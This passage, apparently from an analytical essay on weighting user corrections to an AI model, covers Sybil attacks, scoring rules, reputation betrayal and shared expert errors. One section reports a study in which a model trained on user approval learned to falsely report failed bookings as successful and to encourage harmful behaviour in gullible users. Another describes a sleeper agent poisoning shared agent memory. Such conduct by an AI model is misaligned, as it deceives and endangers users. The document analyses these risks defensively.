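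Douceur concludes that, in practice, only a central authority that matches accounts to people can rule out the attack. An AI company can act as that authority for its own users. But according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, ensuring that each person has only one identity requires a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive. The authority must also discover and revoke stolen identities. Users also give up some privacy in such checks, which a later section discusses.

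An easier defence is to start every account at a weight of zero and raise it only when the user answers check questions correctly. This fails if the test is too short. Suppose an attacker opens 1,000 accounts and, on each, guesses the answers to five questions with two options. About 31 accounts will get all five right. With α and β set to 1, each of those gets a weight of 1.79. If the attacker abandons the other accounts, these 31 can together outvote 25 users who are each right 90% of the time.

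With twenty questions, fewer than one guesser in a million would have a perfect record. But honest newcomers would also have to answer twenty questions before their corrections had any weight.

### Starting again under a new name

Someone with a bad record can escape it by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied communities where this is easy. They found that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members with established good reputations. They also concluded that letting people choose whether their reputation follows them has an inherent social cost.

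Under log-odds weighting, a user who is wrong more often than right on two-answer questions should have a negative weight. But if new accounts start at zero, that user can simply open another one, so the company can't hold anyone below a newcomer's weight for long. It therefore has to give a pharmacist who has just joined the same weight as a known liar who has just opened a new account.

Seminar slides titled *Cheap Pseudonyms* list payment for identifiers as a possible remedy. If each account cost money, people would be slower to discard one, and the company could trust newcomers sooner. But a patient who had noticed a single wrong dose probably wouldn't pay to report it.

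### Influence that users must earn

A user can build an excellent track record by confirming obvious facts, such as that aspirin is a painkiller. Adjusting for difficulty helps, as does Pl@ntNet's practice of counting the species a user has identified instead of the individual plants. The Influence Limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, gives users credit only for what they add to earlier ratings.

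In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe a way to limit each rater's influence on a recommender system, which predicts what a person will like from other people's ratings. The system records how much each rating changes its prediction. When the person receiving the prediction later rates the item, the system works out whether each change made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improving the prediction and lose credit for making it worse. On the next item, the system limits each rater's influence so that the damage they could do is no more than their accumulated credit plus a small allowance.

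Suppose a company applies this to corrections and measures error by the squared difference between its prediction and the truth. It estimates a 50% chance that a dose is wrong, and a user's correction raises the estimate to 80%. If the dose turns out to be wrong, the error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.04, and the user earns 0.21. A second user who repeats the correction, raising the estimate to 85%, earns less than 0.02. Users therefore gain little influence by copying, and none by confirming what the company already knows for certain. But a pharmacist who checked the dose independently would also earn less than 0.02 if their correction came second.

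An account's harm can exceed its past help by at most an allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage its designers will tolerate. Together, n accounts can therefore do net damage of at most c. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new account can add at most 0.001 to the total error.

The system discards some information while honest raters are still earning influence. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c. They also prove that any system with the same protection must have a loss of at least this order, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random. So no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

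The guarantee limits only net damage, so a user could correct a hundred trivial errors and then use all the credit to insert one false dose. To prevent this, a company would have to measure damage by the harm an error does to people, so that fixing typos could never offset a poisoning. The method also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker might gain by misleading later raters. Like a track record, the method eventually needs a verified answer.

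### When honest users gain by misreporting

Scoring can also distort what well-meaning people report. Suppose a company asks users how likely a correction is to be right, then reduces their weights according to how far their answers were from the truth. One user believes the chance is 70%. The table shows this user's expected penalty for answering honestly and for claiming to be certain.

| Answer | Penalty equal to the gap | Penalty equal to the squared gap |
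|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the first penalty, the user keeps more weight by exaggerating. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows how this can damage a group's prediction. In its example, one expert thinks an event has a 49% chance of happening, and another is certain it will. Their average belief is 74.5%, so the group should predict the event. But the first expert does best by reporting 0%, which lowers the average to 50% and leaves the group tied.

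The squared gap removes the temptation to misreport because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a person's expected penalty is lowest only when they report what they believe. Roughgarden and Schrijvers find that the standard weighted majority methods already encourage honesty if the company also measures its own accuracy by squared error.

If the company measures its accuracy by the plain gap, strategic reporting weakens the accuracy it can guarantee. When experts are honest, the standard method that always picks the favoured answer has at most about twice the best expert's loss in the long run. When experts report strategically, its loss can be at least four times the best expert's. The best method of this kind that keeps experts honest limits the loss to about 3.4 times the best expert's. These are worst cases, and in simulations the methods that encourage honesty did substantially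 better than the standard ones.

A user may care less about their own weight than about their share of the group's influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, address this with rules based on betting. One such rule is

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own penalty − average penalty)]

Users bet part of their influence on their answers. A user's share of influence grows if their penalty is below the share-weighted average and shrinks if it is above. The penalties come from a proper scoring rule scaled between 0 and 1, and η, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If two users each have half the influence and receive penalties of 0.04 and 0.64, an η of 0.5 changes their shares to 57.5% and 42.5%. Any share one user loses goes to the others. Users can increase their expected share only by reducing their expected penalty,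 which they do by answering honestly. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of updating rules, only those that amount to a bet of this kind encourage honesty.

In tests on forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, Freeman and colleagues found their rules about as accurate as the standard ones. But the rules guarantee honesty only from people who think no further ahead than their next score. For people who plan ahead, the researchers identified a method that encourages honesty and remained accurate in practice. Stopping someone who is willing to lose influence now to tell a bigger lie later requires a different defence.

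Most corrections come without a probability, and the more common temptation is probably to stay silent when unsure. Suppose a user who is right 90% of the time is only 60% sure that a dose is wrong. If they often reported doses they were this unsure about, their average would fall towards 60%. Yet the company would want this report if it had put the chance of an error at 30%. Crediting users for reducing the squared error of the company's estimate fixes this. If the user can report 60% and the company adopts that estimate, the expected credit is the square of the difference between the two estimates, or 0.09. The expected credit is positive whenever the user's belief differs from the company's.

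### Years of honesty, then a betrayal

For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. In 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts with little visible history complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its creator into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and published a warning in March. The backdoor had not yet reached most stable versions of Linux.

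Jia Tan's track record would have earned a high weight, and for more than two years it would have been deserved, because the patches were mostly real improvements. Freund exposed the attack by investigating the software's behaviour, for which the contributor's reputation was irrelevant. The attack took years of skilled work, but AI agents that write good patches would probably make it easier to maintain many such identities at once.

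*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) simulated such a betrayal in a memory shared by several AI agents. The system scores each agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and blocks agents that score below 0.3 from writing to memory. A "sleeper" agent behaved normally for 100 operations, then spent the next 100 adding entries that contradicted existing ones. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. The paper presents this as a successful defence, but it does not report how many false entries got into memory before the score fell below 0.3.

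An agent's score is the favourable share of its evidence, and each agent starts with two favourable units and one unfavourable. A rough estimate from the published figures is that about 77 of the 100 false entries would have passed if each honest operation added the same amount of favourable evidence and each false entry the same amount of unfavourable evidence. The score would have fallen below 0.5 only after 31 false entries. Under another updating rule described in the paper, which starts agents with a score of 1, about 84 would have passed.

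A longer period of good behaviour makes the problem worse. By the same estimate, an agent with 1,000 honest operations could add about 640 false entries before the system blocked it. Giving old results less weight over time would help. Under Jøsang and Ismail's method with a factor of 0.9, thirteen bad results in a row bring a score below 0.3, however long the good record before them. But every user's score would then depend on a few recent results, so an honest expert could lose a lot of weight through a short run of bad luck.

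SuperLocalMemory also records which agent wrote each entry, so its owner can find and delete everything from an agent that turns out to be malicious, though this would also remove that agent's useful entries.

These estimates assume that the system notices every false entry. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, an October paper on online marketplaces, ask what happens when it doesn't. Their seller knows which phones are faulty and sometimes describes a faulty one as excellent. Admitting a fault raises the seller's reputation, and a lie lowers it only if somebody detects the lie. Otherwise the score stays the same. If the seller lies about a share u of the faulty phones, and each lie has a probability γ of detection, the score settles around

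(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu)

A seller who lies half the time and has a 30% chance of being caught in each lie ends up with a score of 77%, although an accurate score would be 50%. The score is right only if the seller always lies, never lies, or is always caught. The error could be larger for corrections, because a careless reviewer might count every undetected lie as a correct answer, which would raise the score to 85%.

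Buyers who know the detection rate can calculate the true rate of honesty from the score. In the model, a seller facing such buyers gains nothing in the long run from managing the score. A company with its own experts can remove the bias more simply if they audit corrections at random and judge them accurately, because true and false corrections then enter the record at the same rate.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also find that a seller whose score moves slowly can't earn more by repeatedly building up trust and exploiting it than by keeping to one level of honesty. They found exceptions in simulations, such as when demand is seasonal. But the result is about average earnings over a long period. Using up a good reputation once still brings a limited gain, which barely affects that average. This gain may be all an attacker wants; Jia Tan, for example, needed only one backdoor.

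### Checking the claim as well as the sender

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests a defence that does not depend on reputation alone. The researchers had ten AI agents answer the same questions and combined their answers. The agents stand in for users, though real users differ more in what they know. Up to three agents were malicious, and in some tests they built up a good reputation before they attacked.

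Suppose three agents with records of 90% accuracy conspire to give a false answer, while seven honest agents with records of 70% give the true one. With log-odds weights, the conspirators win by 6.59 to 5.93. MiniRep makes this harder by evaluating each answer before counting the votes. It checks how far the answers agree, uses a small language model to assess each one, and screens for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents built on the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

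The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods in each case. The seven include equal voting, Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation, and EigenTrust. The scores are percentages, averaged over several mixes of strong and weak agents.

| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
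| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Recognising emotions (partial credit) | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's advantage in mathematics was about 7.5 points with or without an attack. This suggests that it gained mainly from checking answers rather than from resisting betrayal, and checking answers would also help against honest mistakes. On the other two tasks, it was slightly worse than the best alternative when there was no attack. Among the older methods, equal voting did best on all three tasks without an attack, while a reputation method did best on all three during an attack. A company that expected few attacks might therefore lose a little accuracy by weighting users.

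Zhang and colleagues report results for betrayal after good conduct in eight programming tests. MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three points in five tests, tied in two, and lost by three points in one. Each test had only 100 problems, so these differences amount to a few problems each. The paper does not claim that they are statistically significant.

### Campaigns by real people

Identity checks can't stop people who each have one genuine account and act together. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes examples that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found on X. In March 2025, the account Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. Volunteers wrote a Community Note refuting the claim, and the note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after the post.

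Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about 24 hours, the note lost its status and disappeared from public view. The Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another one had urged subscribers to vote down notes on its posts.

The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but a note's status can also change as ordinary ratings arrive. CJR does not report how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors. A campaign like this may need far fewer people than the 12% of raters at which X's filter failed in simulations, because its members can all rate the same note.

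A company could treat users who repeatedly vote together as one bloc, as Shapley and Grofman proposed for voters who influence one another, but pharmacists who independently report the same wrong doses would look much like a coordinated group. Asking a random sample of qualified users to review a disputed correction is safer because the organisers of a campaign can't choose who votes, though the company would have to wait for enough of those users to reply. X's check based on requested ratings works similarly.

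### When the model learns to game its users

The model can exploit the scoring system too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The users could not see the error, so they approved. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so.

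In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their character descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to reveal the change. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

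The experiment is two years old, and its users were language models. Williams and colleagues did not test what happens if some users' approval counts for more than others', but it is natural to infer that a model trained on weighted approval might learn to please the users with the highest weights. If 2% of users had ten times the normal weight and everyone gave feedback equally often, that 2% would supply about 17% of the total reward. The model could learn to do this without seeing the weights if it could recognise those users by the way they wrote. It might then learn to flatter pharmacists, or to agree with them when they were wrong.

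A company can reduce this risk by using weights only to decide whether a correction is true and leaving them out of any reward for approval. It could also test whether the model gives in to false claims more often when a highly weighted user makes them.

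## When trusted users share an error

Trusted users can mislead an assistant without being dishonest. They may all have learned the same wrong dose from the same textbook, and the extra weight given to their corrections then makes the assistant more likely to accept it. If the company also raises the weights of users whose corrections are accepted, these users' later corrections become more likely to be accepted too.

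### How a false answer gains support

Suppose 20 trusted users, each with a weight of 5, say a dose is 50 mg, and 80 other users, each with a weight of 1, correctly say it is 5 mg. The false answer wins by 100 to 80. The company has no verified answer, so it treats the winning answer as correct. It raises the weight of everyone who voted for 50 mg by 10% and lowers everyone else's by 10%. When the question comes up again, or a similar one that the textbook also gets wrong, the false answer wins by 110 to 72.

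| Vote | Weight behind the false answer | Weight behind the true answer | Trusted users who must switch to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 3 |
| Second | 110 | 72 | 4 |
| Sixth | 161 | 47 | 8 |
| Eleventh | 259 | 28 | 9 |

The false answer's share of the weight rose from 56% to 90% between the first vote and the eleventh, although nobody produced new evidence. If the company keeps a single score for each user, the 80 people who were right have also lost influence on every other subject.

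The loop needs a common source of error, scores based on the consensus answer, and no outside check. Without the shared textbook, the trusted users would rarely be wrong together. If each had an independent 20% chance of error, at least 19 of the 20 would have to make the same mistake to outvote the others, which would happen about once in a trillion votes.

If the company instead kept the weights fixed, or set them using check questions on other drugs, the false answer would still win. But the score would stay at 100 to 80, and three users changing their answers would always be enough to reverse the result.

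An outside check can correct both the answer and the weights. If a pharmacist establishes the right dose after the first vote, the company can immediately replace the false one and adjust the users' weights. The 80 users' total would then be 88, against 90 for the trusted users. After a second verified question on which everyone votes as before, the totals would be 97 and 81, so the 80 users would win the third vote without the pharmacist's help.

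Community Notes and Pl@ntNet both score people against results that their own votes helped to decide. The resulting feedback loops should be weaker than this one, because Community Notes uses reputation only to exclude raters and Pl@ntNet does not penalise mistakes.

### Errors that doctors shared

Medicine provides good evidence that qualified people can share an error, because randomised trials sometimes test what doctors already do. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for medical reversals, which are established practices that a trial finds to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The review covered two leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices. The other 1,644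 included 396 reversals, or about 24%.

National guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial published in 2009, 10% of patients who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% compared with 1%. British and American colleges of obstetricians supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke after 34 weeks of pregnancy but before labour. A 2016 trial found that immediate delivery did not significantly reduce serious infections in newborns and led to more breathing problems than waiting.

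The 24% is not an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. A single trial can also miss a real benefit, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews, which combine the available studies. These reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive for 28%. The rest had no review.

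Later counts gave lower rates. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* identifies 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%) in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. For 41 of the candidate reversals, the researchers found no meta-analysis (a statistical combination of several studies) that could confirm or refute the result.

*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports only 11 reversals, from 10 guidelines, in a sample of 129 published between 1990 and 2019. It counted a reversal only when a newer guideline advised against an older recommendation without recommending a replacement, so advice that a society dropped without comment did not count. The societies cited new evidence for 10 of the 11 reversals.

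These counts show that a licence does not make doctors' errors independent. If an assistant had weighted corrections by medical credentials in 2005, it would probably have recommended the stockings. The counts do not show that lay people would have done better, because none of them includes a lay group. Medical researchers also discovered these errors themselves, by running trials.

### Deference to a leading scientist

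People who might challenge a trusted group may also keep quiet. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. These scientists had worked in 3,076 narrow fields, which the paper compares with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive.

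After a star's death, papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before. The new work included substantial contributions, since papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

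Few of the stars could have blocked these outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three had served on the government panels that judge grant applications, and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent figure. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in fields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars. In fields that had lost a less cited star, they rose by 4%, which was not statistically significant.

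The study does not show that the stars were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues stress that the newcomers' results did not necessarily contradict the prevailing view, and citations measure influence rather than truth. The newcomers' total output also did not increase, so their new papers partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

The study is evidence about which corrections a company never receives. If an assistant labels an answer "confirmed by trusted pharmacists", a nurse who suspects a mistake may decide that objecting is pointless. A company that counts her silence as agreement would become more confident in the answer. Leaving out the label might encourage her to object, but it would also give readers less information about where the answer came from.

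### When early agreement does lasting harm

In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that this bacterium is the main cause of peptic ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer's results discouraged further research, but they were perhaps not the main reason for the delay in discovering this, since doctors may already have been losing interest in the bacterial theory when he published.

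The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how a community can settle on a mistake like this. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the models and tests how far their results hold. In one version, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.

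Only doctors who prescribe the new drug learn anything about it. If an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to go back to the old one, they stop gathering evidence about the new drug and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that groups in which everyone shared results agreed faster but were wrong more often than groups in which each doctor shared results with only two others. In the sparser groups, a few doctors who had not heard about the unlucky run kept prescribing the new drug long enough to show that it was better.

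Rosenstock and colleagues varied the drugs' success rates, the number of patients per round and the size of the group, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Restricting communication helped only when the group was small, each round had few patients, and the two drugs were almost equally good; otherwise it slowed learning.

Early agreement is much less dangerous when the difference between the drugs is large. If each batch has 1,000 patients, a drug with a true success rate of 50.1% will appear to work less than half the time in about 46% of batches. For a drug with a true rate of 55%, this happens in fewer than one batch in a thousand.

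When a company adopts a user's correction, it can ask whether evidence about the answer will keep arriving. A printed drug label stays the same whatever the assistant says, so anyone who checks it can still discover a tenfold error in the assistant's answer. But suppose the assistant recommends one of two settings for a piece of software. If nearly everyone follows the advice, the company will get hardly any reports on how well the other setting works, and the assistant could keep recommending a slightly worse setting for years.

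Weights may make this more likely by reducing the number of people who effectively decide. The 100 users in the opening example count as about 56 equally weighted voters in the first vote and only 24 in the eleventh, by a standard measure that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Zollman's models do not include such weights, so this is only a reason for caution.

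Hiding trusted users' views from one another would preserve disagreement for longer, but delaying agreement also has a drawback. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), mechanisms that keep a scientific community's options open can do harm by preventing it from quickly agreeing on a successful theory.

### When users learn from the model

An assistant can itself be the source of an error that its users share. If it wrongly tells thousands of people that a dose is 50 mg, some of them will remember this and later confirm it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models what happens when an AI and its users learn from one another in this way.

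In one model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes measurements with random error and combines them with the AI's current estimate. The AI combines the users' estimates and reports the result to them. Users treat this report as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their exaggerated confidence.

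Two numbers measure trust. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 accepts the other's confidence in full, and a value of 0 ignores it. With N − 1 users and one AI, the group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it eventually if the product is 1 or less.

Suppose there are 100 users. If both kinds of trust are 0.09, multiplying them together and by the number of users gives 0.81, so old evidence loses about a fifth of its weight on each trip from users to the AI and back. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and old evidence gains about a fifth on each trip. Its weight then grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The new measurements soon have almost no effect, so any errors in the first ones become permanent.

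A more general theorem in the paper allows trust to differ between people, so it also applies when users are weighted. It multiplies the AI's trust in each user by that user's trust in the AI, then adds up the results. If the total is above 1, the group misses the truth. Suppose the AI trusts 20 experts at 0.25 each and 80 other users at 0.05 each. If everyone trusts the AI at 0.1, the total is 0.9, which is safe. If only the experts raise their trust in the AI to 0.15, the total rises to 1.15. A company should therefore worry most about how much its most heavily weighted users depend on the assistant.

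The model assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views, and that their trust stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less in a large group, so having millions of users does not guarantee failure.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, discussed four political and social opinions with an AI "authority" that summarised the group's views. The group ended up near one extreme on all four. But the agents were language models, their prompts presented the authority as an expert, and they received no outside evidence that could have changed their views.

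Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between real users and GPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could examine. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, six versions of the analysis all pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

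Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they do not know why the drops occurred. Less varied conversation does not mean that more people believe something false, and none of the users had weights. The mathematical argument is more useful to a company because it shows that counting a user's agreement with the assistant as independent evidence is a mistake. Corrections are safer in this respect because a user who contradicts the assistant cannot be repeating its current answer, though they could be repeating an old answer or one from another company's model. Lefort and colleagues warned of a related danger in letting Pl@ntNet's model vote on its own future training data.

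### Fewer errors or faster corrections

Shared errors alone don't justify giving experts less weight, because a crowd without experts may be wrong more often and can share errors too, such as popular myths about vaccines. Most laypeople in 2005 had no better evidence about compression stockings than doctors did. In Pl@ntNet's test, giving experienced users more weight preserved far more of the species that botanists had named than a simple majority vote did.

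A fair comparison of equal and weighted voting considers both how often each adopts a false answer and how long that answer lasts. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers. With equal votes, 80 are false, and each lasts a month before someone corrects it. With weighted votes, only 30 are false, but each lasts six months because its supporters have so much influence. Equal voting produces 80 months of false answers, and weighting produces 180. Weighting would be better only if the company could correct the 30 false answers in less than about 2.7 months each.

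These figures are invented, and none of the studies above measures both quantities for experts and a comparable crowd. A real comparison would also have to measure how many people read each false answer and how much harm it did.

### Finding and undoing shared errors

Independent verification is the most direct remedy because it can show that everyone is wrong, but only if it doesn't rely on the source of the error. A second pathologist who used Palmer's stain would probably have confirmed his result, and a pharmacist who consults the trusted users' textbook will confirm their dose. The company should ask reviewers to use a different source or method and not tell them which answer has the most support.

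Letting old scores fade helps much less if the scores still come from consensus answers. In the opening example, the trusted users' most recent results are all marked "correct", so forgetting the older ones would not lower their scores. At most, fading limits how far apart the two groups' scores can get. It helps more once verified answers are available, because a few recent mistakes can then outweigh a long run of results wrongly marked correct, just as they would outweigh the past successes of a trusted user who starts to lie.

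The company can find errors that nobody has reported by re-testing settled answers at random. If it has 10,000 settled answers and can verify 200 a month, a false one will wait an average of 50 months to be checked. Reserving 40 of those monthly checks for the 500 most-read answers would cut their average wait to about a year, but raise the wait for the others to 59 months.

Random checks also provide the error rate needed to compare the schemes. If six of 200 randomly chosen answers are false, the company can estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. Complaints cannot provide this estimate, because trusted users will not report an error that they all share.

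For questions such as which of two software settings to use, re-testing requires somebody to try the rejected option. The company could recommend it to a small random group of users who have agreed to take part, and compare the results. It could not do this with drug doses outside a clinical trial.

When a check reveals an error, the company has to correct both the answer and the changes it caused in users' weights, which may have decided other votes. If the company has stored each vote and the reason for each change in weight, it can restore the 20 trusted users to a weight of 5 and the other 80 to a weight of 1, recalculate the affected votes, and review any answers that change. If it has already retrained the model on those answers, it may also have to return to an earlier version of the model.

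Some users will go on believing that the dose is 50 mg after the company corrects the entry, and they may sincerely "correct" the assistant when it says 5 mg. The company could notify everyone who received the false answer, if it still has a record of them. It should also keep the pharmacist's verification with the new entry, so that these users' corrections do not restore the error.

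## Dissent that deserves a hearing

When trusted users make the same mistake, the people who notice it may have low weights. Many corrections from low-weight users are wrong, so the company can't simply accept them all. It needs a way to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

Dissent deserves a hearing if the user believes the claim, isn't trying to mislead, and offers support that someone else can examine, such as a source, an observation or an argument. Dissent that meets this test is legitimate even if it turns out to be mistaken. The test can't depend on who is right, because nobody knows that yet. A hearing means that someone examines the support, whatever the user's weight, but it doesn't entitle the dissent to a place in a shared update.

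Good faith is hard to observe directly, but a company can look for signs of bad faith, such as an undisclosed commercial interest or a citation to a source that doesn't contain the claim.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A user can disagree with the consensus answer for very different reasons, and the model should learn something different in each case.

| Kind of disagreement | Example of a correction | What the model should learn |
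|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Antibiotics cure colds." | To keep its answer, and perhaps to explain better that viruses cause colds |
| True minority claim | "The manufacturer lowered the maximum dose last month." | The new dose, once someone has checked the new label |
| Open dispute | "The 2008 recession reduced death rates." | That researchers disagree, and what each side relies on |
| Difference of values | "A few good weeks at home matter more than two extra months in hospital." | To explain the trade-off and ask what the patient wants |

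Suppose each of these four users sends ten similar corrections and other users reject them all. Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives every one of them the same reputation, 0.08. A low score is reasonable for the person who thinks antibiotics cure colds, but the person who read the new label deserves a high one. The other two haven't made an error that anyone can demonstrate, so their corrections shouldn't count for or against their accuracy.

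Many corrections mix facts and values. For example, the claim that a treatment "isn't worth it" depends partly on how much longer patients live with it, which trials can measure, and partly on what a patient would give up for that time. A reviewer can check the survival figures and leave the rest to the patient. If the user is describing their own priorities, the assistant can remember them for that user alone.

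### Marshall and Warren's claim

In January 1983, Barry Marshall, a young hospital doctor in Western Australia, asked to present a report to the country's society of gastroenterologists. He and a pathologist, Robin Warren, had found spiral bacteria in patients' stomachs, and Marshall argued that these might cause ulcers. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that the society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions it received, but not Marshall's. Eleven years later, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics.

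Suppose an AI assistant in January 1983 told people that excess acid causes peptic ulcers, and Marshall and Warren corrected it, saying that a bacterium causes most of them.

Their correction would have had real support from a study of 100 patients, described in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). The bacteria were present in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. But only 13 patients had duodenal ulcers, and the study could not show whether the bacteria had caused the ulcers or merely settled in stomachs that were already damaged.

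Doctors had other reasons for doubt. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) recounts that two researchers in the early twentieth century had blamed ulcers on other bacteria, but later researchers could not reproduce their findings. Several scientists who saw bacteria in stomachs thought the bacteria were accidental or a consequence of the ulcer. Treatments that reduced acid also worked fairly well.

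Credentials would have helped Marshall and Warren only a little. Marshall had held a medical degree since 1974, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, and was a senior registrar, a rank below consultant. If the company had given every verified doctor a weight of 2.20, the pair's combined weight would have been 4.40, and any three doctors who blamed acid would have outvoted them. A scheme that ranked specialists above other doctors would have made their position worse.

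Weighting by track record might have hurt Marshall and Warren. A company that took its check questions from the textbooks of the day would have marked "bacteria" as a wrong answer to a question about the cause of ulcers. If it had judged answers by later outcomes instead, it might have had to wait until the panel's verdict in 1994. Warren could still have had a good record in a relevant skill, reading biopsies, since that was his job.

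They would probably have scored worst on reputation. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* quotes Marshall's later remark that, to gastroenterologists, the idea was "like saying the Earth is flat". One former sceptic told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". A score based on other doctors' votes would have rated him about the same as someone who believed the Earth was flat.

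Under domain-specific trust, the result would have depended on how the company classified the claim. *Delayed gratification*, an article about the slow acceptance of the theory, describes a workshop in Brussels where Marshall next presented his results. Microbiologists began projects to look for the bacteria, while many gastroenterologists scoffed. If the company had filed the correction under digestive disease, those gastroenterologists would have had the highest weights. If it had split the correction in two, pathologists and microbiologists could have judged whether the bacteria were there, and the question of what caused the ulcers would have stayed open.

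In 1983, the assistant should probably have said that most doctors blamed acid, that a small study had found a bacterium in nearly all of its ulcer patients, and that nobody yet knew whether it was the cause. None of the four grounds would have led a company to that answer, but a reviewer who read the study could have written it. Even "most ulcers" later had to be qualified, since Thagard notes that drugs such as aspirin cause about 35% of gastric ulcers.

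The case is also a biased sample of dissent, because people remember it for Marshall turning out to be right. According to Thagard's figures, the society turned down seven other submissions that year. A rule that would have accepted Marshall's claim outright might have accepted those as well.

### Surprisingly popular answers

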